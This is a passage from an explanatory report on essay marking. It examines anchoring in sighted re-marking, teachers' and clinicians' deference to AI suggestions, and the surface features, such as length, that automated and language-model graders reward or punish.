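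The examiners had chosen the scripts for the visible check themselves, knew that it counted, and almost certainly did it first, so some of the contrast may be real. Billington then had the principal examiner re-mark clean copies of 157 scripts from five of these examiners' ordinary work. The differences ranged from 5% to 12%, compared with 2% to 5% for the same five in the visible check. She concedes that the principal examiner would probably have found smaller differences if he had seen the marks. An examiner's apparent accuracy therefore depends partly on whether the person checking can see the original marks.

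*The use of 'live' versus photocopied scripts in the first phase sample* (Meadows, 2006) reports similar evidence from a larger set of records, the first scripts that more than 500 examiners submitted for checking. In seven of eight subjects, examiners' marks differed more from their seniors' marks on clean photocopies than on scripts where the senior could see the examiner's marks. Meadows and Baird had reported the same pattern in 2005. Meadows offers anchoring as one explanation, but also notes that the photocopies had a mark fixed in advance, which left the senior less room to accept a reasonable alternative.

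### When the sighted mark is the better one

Hiding the first mark from the second reader doesn't necessarily give students better marks. Ofqual tested this in 2015, using the procedure for students in England who question their results. A senior examiner reviewed the script with the original marks in view and was supposed to change them only if they couldn't be justified. Some critics called this rubber-stamping, while others complained that reviewers made too many changes of one or two marks, replacing one legitimate mark with another.

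Ofqual recruited 32 senior examiners to re-mark 280 scripts from three exams under four procedures. All the scripts had been through a real review in 2014.

| Procedure | What the examiner saw | Closeness to the estimated true score |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted review | Original marks and comments | Second best |
| Sighted review with a tolerance | The same, but researchers cancelled any change of up to 2 (or up to 3) marks | Worse than plain sighted review, and worse with 3 than with 2 |
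| Single blind re-mark | A clean script | About level with the tolerance procedure |
| Two blind marks, then discussion | A clean script, then the other examiner's marks | Best |

Two blind marks with discussion put 86% of scripts within 2 marks of the estimated true score, compared with 74% for the original marks. Sighted review trailed this method by about 5 to 6 percentage points. The single blind re-mark did worst of all on the exam most like essay marking, which had only medium and long answers.

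A serious objection to blind re-marking is that a blind reader can misread an answer or overlook a point that the first examiner had already credited, when the purpose of a second reader is to get the student the right mark. The examiners reported that a common reason for differences between their blind marks was that one of them had overlooked something creditworthy. A sighted reviewer can draw on the first examiner's work, so anchoring may do less harm to the accuracy of the mark than starting again. The examiners seem to have agreed, since 14 of the 31 who answered a questionnaire thought the existing review was the best process, and none chose the single blind re-mark.

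Reviewers who could see the original mark still corrected a very large error. On one exam, the largest correction was 44 or 45 marks under every procedure, presumably to the same script. On the other two exams, the spread of mark changes was smaller in sighted review than in blind re-marking, by about a quarter on one and a third on the other, which suggests a w of roughly 0.26 and 0.33. These weights may be lower than those from the earlier experiments because spread depends most on the largest changes, and the original mark probably influences reviewers least when its error is large.

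### How Ofqual knew the right mark

Ofqual estimated each script's true score by averaging all its single blind re-marks. Judging from the numbers of examiners and scripts, there were about eight such marks per script on two of the exams and twelve on the third. Averaging them fits the definition of a true score, but it doesn't treat the four procedures equally.

A single blind re-mark is part of the average it is compared with, so it looks closer to the true score than it really is. The two blind marks that examiners discussed were also part of that average, so discussion gets a similar advantage. The original marks, which contribute to every sighted review, weren't in the average. The table shows how much this matters when eight equally accurate markers have unrelated errors. It treats the discussed mark as the midpoint of the two blind ones, and sighted review as a blend with w = 0.5.

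| Procedure | Real error variance | Apparent error variance against an average of eight blind marks |
|---|---|---|
| Single blind re-mark | 100% | 88% |
| Midpoint of two blind marks | 50% | 38% |
| Sighted review, w = 0.5 | 50% | 50% to 63% |

The figure for sighted review depends on whether the reviewer repeats her own errors when she later marks the same script blind. If she does, the overlap somewhat benefits her sighted mark too, and the lower end of the range applies.

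The bias favors the single blind re-mark over sighted review, so it can't explain why sighted review did better. But it could account for some or all of the 5 to 6% lead that two blind marks had over sighted review, because this measure would put the blind pair ahead even if the two procedures were equally accurate.

Another possible bias makes sighted review look better. Every examiner did the two sighted procedures first, so they had seen some or all of the scripts with their original marks before marking them "blind". If they remembered those marks, the average of the blind marks would lean towards the original, and marks anchored to the original would look closer to that average. Ofqual thought that examiners were unlikely to remember, given how many scripts they marked. That seems reasonable for exact marks, though a vague memory that a script was weak could have had an effect.

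Vidal Rodeiro's experiment allows a check that avoids both problems, because assistant examiners had also marked all of her scripts blind. In English, the assistants' marks correlated at 0.74 with the sighted re-marks, 0.70 with the original marks, and 0.68 with the seniors' blind re-marks. The order was the same in Greek, but the differences were tiny. This supports Ofqual's finding, because the sighted re-marks agreed best with the marks of examiners who had never seen the original marks.

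However, the same correlations imply that averaging the original English mark with the senior's blind mark would have given about 0.75. Sighted review did no better than that, and averaging would also have kept both marks on record.

Ofqual didn't test combining a blind re-mark with the original mark. Its single blind re-mark replaced the original, whereas its sighted review drew on both examiners' opinions. The result shows that discarding an opinion makes the final mark less accurate, but it doesn't show that seeing the first mark is harmless to the second reader's judgment. Sighted review is a defensible choice for a student who wants one accurate mark on appeal, but it is a poor way to find out how often the first marker is wrong.

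On one exam, a tolerance that ignored changes of up to 2 marks raised the share of scripts with no change from 20% to 74%. It also moved marks further from the estimated true score, so the small changes evidently carried information. Ofqual's explanation is that the tolerance suppressed the examiners' expert judgement. Anchoring could also contribute, because an examiner who disagrees more strongly with the first mark may still change it only slightly. A school that keeps the machine's mark unless the teacher's differs by more than 2 would discard many of these corrections.

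Some reviewers also seem to give the first mark more weight than others do. Seventeen of the 31 examiners agreed that in live reviews they were mainly looking to confirm the original marks, and seven disagreed. Twelve said they marked everything again and gave the candidate the new mark, while 12 said they did not, although all were nominally doing the same job. Ofqual concluded that a student's chance of a changed mark might depend partly on which examiner reviewed the script.

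The consequences for the student may also affect the second mark. On one exam, examiners in the experiment lowered 38% of marks in sighted review, while the real reviews of the same scripts had lowered 23%. The share of marks raised was similar in both. Ofqual suggests that reviewers may be reluctant to take marks from a real candidate, although the examiners may also have become slightly more severe in the months between the real reviews and the experiment. If reluctance is the reason, a second reader is less likely to correct a mark that is too high than one that is too low, even when she has noticed the error.

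### When a machine gives the first mark

Both markers were human in all of these experiments. The explanations for anchoring don't require the first mark to come from a person, since even a number from a wheel of fortune can move an estimate. But the effect may be stronger or weaker when the first mark comes from AI, because a teacher might trust software more or less than a colleague. The next section covers how people treat a mark from AI, including an experiment with Greek teachers.

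Ofqual's finding that sighted review improves accuracy is harder to apply to AI grading, because it depends on the kind of errors the first marker makes. Meadows and Billington (2005), in *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability*, explain that classical test theory assumes marking errors are random. Random errors partly cancel when a second opinion contributes to the mark. Human examiners have consistent habits too, but a large exam has many first markers, so a student with an unusual writing style may or may not get one who dislikes it. With an AI grader, the same habit can affect every student who writes that way.

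Suppose a machine marks a certain kind of good essay 3 marks too low on average. If teachers review these essays with w = 0.5 and have no bias of their own, the reported marks will be 1.5 too low on average. With w = 0.67, they will be 2 too low. Adding more essays or teachers doesn't reduce this average error, because each teacher starts from a mark that is wrong in the same direction.

The language models that Corsi and colleagues tested made a different kind of systematic error. They shrank a 10-point gap between two assignments to about 3 points. A teacher who moved halfway towards such marks would put the assignments 6.5 points apart. The stronger student would lose marks and the weaker one would gain them, but neither recorded mark would necessarily look odd.

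In the first example, averaging the machine's mark with a blind mark would leave the same 1.5-mark error, so blind marking doesn't fix the problem by itself. But the school would have the blind marks on record. Across many essays of that kind, they would average 3 above the machine's, and the school could correct for the difference. With sighted review at w = 0.67, the average gap would be only 1. The school could still detect it with enough essays if it looked at that kind of essay separately, but it would take the machine's error to be a third of its real size.

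On Vidal Rodeiro's English scripts, a systematic difference between senior and original examiners almost disappeared when the seniors could see the original marks. The original examiners had given an average of 22.1 out of 40. The seniors averaged 25.3 when they marked blind and 22.7 when they could see the original marks. Anyone who had only the sighted marks would have concluded that the two groups applied nearly the same standard, even though the seniors' blind average was more than 3 marks higher than the original average.

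## Automation bias: whether a mark from AI is corrected less often

Second readers might defer to a mark from AI more than to a colleague's, or less. Either could be a mistake. Psychologists call it *automation bias* when people give a machine's output more weight than it merits, and so miss or repeat its errors, and *algorithm aversion* when they give it too little. Experiments with teachers and doctors have found signs of both, sometimes in the same people.

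The classic experiment on automation bias, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), compared how people performed on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. A report to NASA on the same research, Skitka's *Automation*, distinguishes *omission errors*, in which people fail to notice a problem because the machine didn't detect it, from *commission errors*, in which they follow a machine's instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it. A teacher makes an omission error if she overlooks a copied paragraph because the AI grader did, and a commission error if she confirms a 5 that the AI wrongly gave an essay.

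Eighty students monitored for 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone, and half of them had a computer's help. The computer failed to announce six of the events and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the researchers had told them that the computer could be wrong and the gauges were always right. They underestimated how reliable the computer was, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%.

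Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the results should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design. Yet the students with the computer responded correctly to more events overall (88.67 out of 100, against 83.68), because it helped them on the 88 events where it worked. They did better on average but worse where the computer was wrong, like the teacher who moves halfway towards a machine's mark.

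Anchoring and automation bias can both lead a teacher to confirm a wrong mark of 5. Any number can cause anchoring, including one from a colleague or a wheel of fortune. Automation bias occurs only with a machine, but the machine's output doesn't have to be a number. The students in the simulator, for example, were following instructions to press buttons. To isolate the effect of believing that a mark came from a machine, an experimenter has to show everyone the same number and vary only whether they are told it came from a person or a machine.

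### One wrong mark, two labels

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Each teacher saw a short exercise in their own subject, marked 5 out of 10, and a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest that an AI system had.

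The 5 was too low in the harsh case, where four of the five answers were correct and the fair mark was 8. It was too high in the lenient case, where only one answer was correct and the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave their own marks, and the researchers measured how far these were from the fair mark.

| | Fair mark | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
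|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh case | 8 | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Lenient case | 2 | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from AI ended up further from the fair mark. After adjusting for teachers' subject, county, age and other characteristics, the difference was 0.300, which divided by 1.384 gives the headline figure of 22%. The raw averages differ by 0.200, or 14%.

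Goulas and colleagues say that teachers were less likely to correct the AI's harsh mark, but they measured how far teachers moved the mark on average. A difference of 0.3 could arise if an extra one in ten teachers left the 5 unchanged instead of giving an 8, or if every teacher raised the mark by 0.3 less. A school that counts how often teachers override the AI would notice the first pattern but not the second.

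In the lenient case, the experiment detected no difference between the labels, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in the harsh case. Teachers may therefore also defer to lenient marks from AI. Under both labels, teachers left a bigger gap when the mark was too high than when it was too low. This fits Ofqual's suggestion that reviewers are reluctant to take marks away, though some teachers may have thought that 2 was too low.

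The finding depends on separating the harsh cases from the lenient ones. Averaged over both, the gap is only about 0.04 of a mark wider under the AI label. The public registration that preceded the experiment, Goulas and Megalokonomou's *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (2024), describes the comparison between labels but doesn't mention harsh and lenient cases. When the researchers analyzed both cases together, they found that the label's effect differed significantly between them. I would still want to see the same asymmetry in a second experiment before relying on it.

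### Deference without trust

After giving their mark, the teachers rated the supposed grader's ability, comprehension, fairness, intent and responsibility. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings to estimate what explained the AI label's effect in the harsh case. They attribute 73% of the effect to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. The figures total more than 100% because the ratings overlap and the analysis takes them one at a time. The researchers suggest that teachers let a strict machine's mark stand because the machine looks competent.

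This explanation has two problems. First, teachers rated the grader after deciding on the mark, so a teacher who had left the 5 alone might have rated the grader highly to justify her decision. Second, the paper reports that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both cases, although the difference was smaller in the harsh case. If teachers defer to graders they consider able, they should have deferred less to the AI.

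In an interview for Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026), Megalokonomou said of the teachers that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant." The students in the flight simulator also underrated the computer but still followed its wrong instructions. A school therefore can't assume that a teacher who distrusts AI will check its marks carefully.

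The label had a clear effect in the harsh case among teachers under 51 (0.463 of a mark), those with postgraduate degrees (0.442), humanities teachers (0.533) and those confident with technology (0.486). The effect was small and not statistically significant among teachers who were older, had no postgraduate degree, taught science or were less confident with technology. A significant effect in one group and not in another doesn't establish that the groups differ, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution because some of the intervals overlap. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* therefore overstates the evidence when it describes the younger, more educated and more confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The result for humanities teachers would matter most for essay marking if it were confirmed.

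### What the label experiment leaves out

Every teacher saw a 5, so the experiment can't show what they would have given without it. If they would all have given 8 in the harsh case, the gap of 1.384 implies a weight of 0.46 on a colleague's mark, and the extra 0.300 raises it to 0.56 for AI. But when the teachers marked sample exercises earlier in the survey without a suggested mark, their marks had a standard deviation of more than 2. Some of the gap might have existed anyway, and the true weights would then be lower. The experiment isolates the effect of the label, and the total effect of a mark from AI could be much larger than 0.3.

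The task was also much simpler than marking an essay. The answers were already marked correct or incorrect, so a teacher only had to count the correct ones and double the number. Even so, the average gap was well over a mark. Essays don't come with answers already marked this way, and Goulas and colleagues point out that this could make teachers rely on the AI more or prompt them to think harder for themselves. Each teacher also saw only one suggested mark, in a survey that typically took about seven minutes. A teacher who reviews hundreds of AI marks could learn where the AI goes wrong, but could also get tired or complacent.

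### Radiologists who saw wrong suggestions

Experiments with radiologists, who often read images with AI assistance, come closer to measuring AI's total influence on a human reader. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

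| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are measured against performance with right advice, not with no advice, so they include any help the right suggestions gave. The researchers also made up the suggestions, and a real product might be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. The participants never saw the same suggestions attributed to a colleague. A wrong rating from a senior radiologist might have misled them just as badly, so the experiment doesn't separate automation bias from anchoring.

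*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that did include readings without AI. Nine readers each looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI wrongly flagged an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. The numbers imply only three readers at each level of experience, so this result offers little reassurance to schools with experienced teachers. In the mammogram experiment, even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

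### Experts who give the machine too little weight

People don't always defer to machines. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on algorithm aversion find it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns about both aversion and automation bias. There are signs of aversion in grading too. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which 19 teachers valued an AI platform's written feedback but distrusted its scores. Given the Greek teachers' behavior, though, how people use a machine's advice is better evidence than what they say about it.

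Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists estimate the probability of abnormalities in chest X-rays, with and without an AI's predictions. Some read the same X-ray both ways, which gives the blind baseline that the Greek experiment lacked. Measured against the combined opinion of five specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of human and AI would have been more accurate still.

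Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and fell when the AI was unsure.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence. A perfect reasoner in the model gives a weight of 1 to her own reading and 1 to whatever the AI adds. The radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI's prediction only 0.26, which the researchers call automation neglect. But the radiologists also treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, though both came from the same X-ray.

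Suppose the AI's prediction, taken alone, should multiply the odds of disease by 4. A radiologist who gives it a weight of 0.26 multiplies them by about 1.4 (4 to the power 0.26). If the AI has detected something she missed, this change is too small. If the prediction rests on a shadow she has already taken into account, the change is too large, because she shouldn't change the odds at all. The same low weight can therefore reflect aversion to the AI on one X-ray and automation bias on another.

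A teacher can make the same mistake. Suppose she would give an essay 6, after taking off marks for poor spelling, and then sees that the AI gave it 4. If the AI's mark is lower mainly because of the spelling, moving down to 5 penalizes the student twice for the same fault. Moving down would make more sense if the AI had found a factual error that she missed. She can't tell which of these happened from the mark alone.

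The average also conceals differences between people. About 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI's help, so roughly half did not.

In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) ran a label experiment that gave nearly the opposite result to the Greek one. They asked 372 Danish family doctors to judge whether hypothetical patients had a urinary tract infection, first from the symptoms and then with one more piece of information. Some doctors learned it was the result of a dipstick test, the standard quick urine test, and others that it was an AI prediction. The two were equally accurate, but the doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI, and around a third of them largely ignored it.

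If that third of doctors didn't respond to the AI at all, the others must have responded to it nearly 90% as strongly as doctors did to the dipstick. Much of the aversion may therefore come from a minority. The doctors who ignored the AI worked in clinics that used less technology, but their prescribing and clinical practice were otherwise similar to those of other doctors.

The doctors also used the AI less skilfully than the dipstick. This kind of dipstick detects about 81% of infections and gives a negative result for about 58% of people without one. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds of infection by about 1.9, while a negative one divides them by about 3. Doctors allowed for this difference with the dipstick but not with the AI. They responded about correctly to a positive AI result but too little to a negative one, so they prescribed more antibiotics after a negative AI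 result than after a negative dipstick. When they saw both the dipstick result and an AI prediction that already incorporated it, they counted the dipstick result twice.

The Greek and Danish results are compatible because the two experiments compared AI with different things. The teachers compared it with an anonymous colleague who had made an obvious mistake, and the doctors compared it with a test they had used for years. People may give AI more weight than a careless colleague but less than a familiar test. In both experiments, people also seemed more willing to accept bad news from AI than good news, whether the bad news was a harsh mark or a positive test result. That could be a coincidence, since Agarwal's radiologists readily lowered their estimates when the AI reported high confidence that nothing was wrong.

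### What an acceptance rate can't show

Outside experiments, evidence on deference usually comes from logs of how often people accept a machine's suggestions. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports such a log from an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan, with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. The system, FeedbackWriter, split the marking criteria into items, such as whether the essay explains that both consumers and producers bear the burden of a tax. For each item, a language model highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the essay met the criterion, and drafted a comment. The teaching assistants saw these beside the essay and could reverse any judgement with a click.

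The assistants approved 21,523 of the AI's judgements (88.7%) and reversed 2,747. Lu and colleagues take the reversals as evidence that the assistants didn't accept suggestions blindly. In interviews, the assistants said they made their own judgement before checking the AI's. The assistants reversed more than four judgements per essay on the first assignment and fewer than one on the second, where the criteria were clearer. This suggests that they were responding to the quality of the AI's judgements, although a different group of assistants used the AI on the second assignment.

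A human expert separately judged 60 of the course's essays on 35 items each and agreed with the AI 84.6% of the time. If the expert was right and those essays were typical, the AI was wrong on 15.4% of items. The assistants reversed only 11.3% of its judgments. Even if every reversal corrected a real error, about a quarter of the AI's errors went uncorrected, and the share was higher if some reversals were mistakes.

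We still can't tell whether the assistants deferred to the AI or would have made the same errors themselves, because no assistant judged the same items without seeing the AI's answer. The table estimates how they might have judged those items without it, assuming that their errors were unrelated to the AI's.

| Assistants' accuracy without AI | Expected blind agreement with the AI | Share of disagreements that would have to disappear to reach 88.7% |
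|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.6% | 27% |
| 95% | 81.1% | 40% |
| 90% | 77.7% | 49% |
| 84.6% (same as the AI) | 73.9% | 57% |

On this assumption, the AI must have influenced the assistants, because even perfect assistants would have agreed with it only 84.6% of the time without seeing its judgements. But if they tended to make the same errors as the AI, they could have agreed with it 88.7% of the time blind. The log is therefore consistent both with assistants who never deferred to the AI and with assistants who dropped more than half of their disagreements with it.

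Lu and colleagues also cite the 88.7% as support for the AI's accuracy. This is partly circular, because the assistants could see the AI's judgements when they made their own. Assistants who used the AI also scored more consistently than those who didn't. The AI may have helped them apply the criteria properly, or led them all to the same errors.

A blind baseline would measure how far the AI changed the assistants' marks, but not whether the changes were right. Several assistants said that the AI caught mistakes they had overlooked, and changing a mark for that reason is good marking. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found a similar mixture among trainee radiologists, who sometimes changed a mammogram rating because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. Telling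 justified agreement from deference requires both a blind judgement and an outside standard, such as the expert's, for the same items.

The assistants noticed that the AI tended to be stricter than they were, and some preferred this. One explained that if the AI wrongly approved an item, "I might skip over something". That would be an omission error, but it would appear as a success in the acceptance rate.

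The AI may well have been useful overall. Students whose assistants used it wrote revised essays that scored about 5 percentage points higher, though those scores came from the same kind of AI judgement. The students did no better on a later test marked by people who didn't know which students had received AI-assisted feedback.

### Two trials with a control group

Two registered trials include teachers who mark without AI, so they could measure the total pull that the Greek experiment couldn't.

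*How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) describes a plan to recruit 1,500 teachers to mark several short exercises. Some would see no suggested mark, some a mark from AI, and some the same mark with a brief rationale. The accuracy of the suggested marks would also vary, to show whether teachers accept good advice and reject bad advice, or just accept more of any advice that comes with an explanation.

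In the other trial, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali's *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), 3,000 teachers were to mark real handwritten work. A third would work without AI, a third would have an ordinary chatbot, and a third an assistant that the researchers had set up to be either fair or harsh. The researchers also planned to vary the student's name to test whether AI reduces or increases bias against particular groups. Because teachers could choose how much to use the chatbot, the trial would measure the effect of having AI available, which may be smaller than the effect of seeing the AI's mark.

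Neither registry entry reports results. The planned end dates were January and July 2026, but in August 2026 Monash Business School still described research on whether AI reduces or amplifies teachers' grading biases as a future project.

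## Surface features that AI graders reward or punish

If a teacher reviewing an AI grader's marks knows which kinds of essays it tends to misjudge, she can check those most closely. Many of its mistakes involve surface features, which are countable properties such as length or spelling that may accompany quality but don't constitute it. Older scoring engines could give high marks to long, fluent essays that said very little. Several recent studies find that language models instead mark down long, well-developed essays for small errors.

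### How length can stand in for quality

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a mark reflects the ability the exam board wants to measure, such as building an argument. An engine can agree closely with human markers and still have poor construct validity if it reaches similar marks by measuring something else. Les Perelman, a writing specialist at MIT and a critic of automated scoring, makes this point in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*. Supporters first defended the engines by showing how closely they replicated human marks, which he argues proved insufficient.

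In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020), Perelman compares grading essays by their surface features to judging people by their bookshelves. Someone with a large home library is probably well read, but anyone can buy books to look well read, and interior decorators buy them by the foot.

Suppose, for example, that an engine predicts essay marks from length alone, and its builders fit it to five essays that a teacher has marked out of 10.

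| Essay | Words | Teacher's mark | Engine's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 200 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 300 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 400 | 4 | 6 |
| E | 500 | 8 | 7 |

The best-fitting line predicts 2 marks for every essay, plus 1 for every 100 words. Its predictions correlate with the teacher's marks at 0.79 and are off by 0.8 of a mark on average, which looks respectable.

Now a student hands in 800 words with almost no content, and the engine gives the essay 10 while the teacher gives it 1. Another student makes an excellent case in 250 words and gets 4.5 from the engine and 9 from the teacher. Agreement statistics can hide such failures. If the 800-word essay were among 1,000 ordinary ones with the same pattern as these five, the correlation would fall only from 0.79 to 0.78.

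Human marks follow essay length almost as closely. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, report a correlation of 0.71 between length and human marks on nearly 25,000 American school essays. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring*, marked 1,199 other school essays by length alone. These marks agreed with the human marks at a kappa of 0.52, compared with 0.77 between two human markers. All four small language models they tested did worse than length, and the best reached a kappa of 0.39.

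Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, describe a natural link between writing well under time pressure and writing a lot. Length is therefore decent evidence of ability when students are simply trying to write a good essay, but much weaker evidence if they start writing at length because they expect marks for it.

Real engines use more than length. Cahill and colleagues list twelve features in the 2016 version of e-rater, the engine built by the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE. They cover qualities including grammar, vocabulary, sentence variety and organization. But features with other names can still measure length. Perelman reports that e-rater has measured "development" and "organization" by counting the parts of an essay and taking their average length.

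### Essays written to fool e-rater

ETS was an early critic of its own engine, e-rater. For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2002) invited specialists in writing, linguistics, language testing and software to write essays that they thought e-rater would mark too high or too low. Human readers marked the same essays. According to *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement against machine scoring by the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE), the human readers came within a point of each other 92% of the time, while e-rater came within a point of them 65% of the time.

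The specialists found it easier to get a mark that was too high from e-rater than one that was too low. Some of the overmarked essays repeated whole paragraphs. Others echoed the question's key phrases and agreed with its claim without analyzing it. The undermarked essays used subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions.

The 65% doesn't measure how well e-rater did on ordinary work, because these writers were trying to beat it. In their original 2001 report, Powers and colleagues concluded only that such engines may fail if they are the only method of scoring a high-stakes test. In a 2014 summary, Powers and colleagues added that later versions of e-rater flag this kind of repetition and send the essay straight to human raters. That deals with the padded essays, but it doesn't help a student who isn't trying to fool the engine and whose transitions are too subtle for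 it to detect.

The same team also compared e-rater's marks with evidence from outside the test, such as students' grades in writing-intensive courses and their own accounts of their writing ability. This tests construct validity more directly than measuring agreement with human markers does. According to NCTE, the human marks correlated better with this evidence than e-rater's did, although both correlations were low. The comparison depends on the quality of the outside evidence, and students may not be reliable judges of their own writing.

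In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates went further. They wrote a program, the BABEL Generator, that turns one to three keywords into an essay of mostly grammatical nonsense. One of its sentences reads "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" All four engines that the group could get access to gave its essays high marks. (Pearson, another testing company, had already refused to let Perelman test its engine, on the ground that he wanted "to show why it doesn't work".)

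Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to a GRE practice website, where e-rater marked them on a scale of 1 to 6. All of them got at least a 4, and 16 got a 6. Fourteen of those 16 were close to the maximum length the site accepted.

In response, Cahill and colleagues at ETS trained a program to detect BABEL essays using features that e-rater already measures, and it distinguished them from genuine essays without error. They then ran it on 434,656 responses from live tests, and it flagged 76, or about one in 5,700. Human experts had already given all 76 either the lowest mark or no mark. In high-stakes tests, a person usually reviews any response that e-rater flags. Texas has a similar arrangement, which a later section covers.

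Perelman thinks this solves a problem that doesn't exist, since no student can run the generator in an exam hall. But students can learn milder versions of the same habits, which he says test-preparation companies teach. He also notes that the updated e-rater still scored most BABEL essays between 3 and 5, and gave almost all 5s on one task for English learners. These scores matter less if a flag sends the essay to a person, but they suggest that the engine's features still barely reflected whether an essay made sense.

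Cahill and colleagues agree that BABEL essays are an extreme case. They also tried a more general measure, which estimates how closely an essay's words relate in meaning. It separated nonsense from genuine essays to some degree, but how well it worked depended on the task.

It is less clear how far milder padding raises marks. Cahill and colleagues describe a 2014 ETS experiment that replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater mark. Perelman objects that this changes only about ten words in a 200-word essay. Another 2014 study tried several simple tricks on three engines that mark short answers and found some much easier to fool than others. The researchers concluded that nobody could predict this from an engine's design, so a school would have to test the engine it uses.

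A second reader would spot a BABEL essay immediately, even if she saw that the engine had given it a 6. A padded essay that deserves 5 out of 10 but gets 7 from the engine is harder to catch, because a 7 looks plausible and seeing it may lead her to give a higher mark.

### Memorized text and differences between groups

Perelman cites a 2012 study by ETS researchers that compared e-rater's marks with human raters' marks on the GRE's six-point scale. E-rater gave essays from mainland China over half a point more than human raters did, and it gave African American test-takers, particularly men, lower marks.

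The ETS researchers suggested that memorized text could explain part of the difference for mainland China. Some coaching schools there had students memorize long passages to reproduce in the exam. Testers call this "shell" text because a student can wrap it around almost any topic. A human who notices that it is slightly off the question may give it a fairly low mark, while an engine that measures grammar and structure gives it credit for both.

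Perelman suggests another possible cause: e-rater detects some kinds of error better than others. In studies, its classroom version caught only about 40% of article errors ("a" and "the") and 25% of preposition errors. It was much better at catching non-standard verb forms. An engine like this would miss many of the errors typical of Mandarin speakers but detect the verb forms of African American English, even in essays that a human reader thought equally good.

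In a later ETS study, *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (2018), Ramineni and Williamson combined statistical analysis with human review of the essays. They found that human raters seemed to follow conditional rules, while e-rater adds up weighted features. For example, suppose an engine averages a language mark and a content mark, each out of 6. A polished essay that barely addresses the question might get 6 for language and 1 for content, so the engine would give it 3.5. A human rater might instead follow a rule that caps such essays at 2.

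The study aimed to suggest causes and did not determine whether e-rater, the human raters or both were at fault. Human raters can also reward the wrong things (discussed in the next section).

According to Ramineni and Williamson, these differences did not harm students' results, because the GRE used e-rater only to check a human mark. This arrangement also let ETS detect the differences, because the human marks were independent of e-rater. If the human raters had seen e-rater's marks first, anchoring would probably have hidden part of the differences.

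### What language models mark down

A language model doesn't add up a fixed list of features, and it can often tell whether an essay addresses the question, so it would probably not give BABEL's nonsense essays high scores. But it has its own scoring tendencies, which differ from e-rater's.

*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher et al., 2026) compared human marks on 5,269 essays with marks from six GPT and Llama models. The models tended to give higher marks than humans did to short or undeveloped essays, and lower marks to longer essays with minor grammar or spelling errors. The researchers then read the essays with the largest disagreements. The overmarked essays were often readable but thin, and the models had credited them for addressing the question. The undermarked essays were well developed, and the models often commented on small errors that the human markers had let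 pass.

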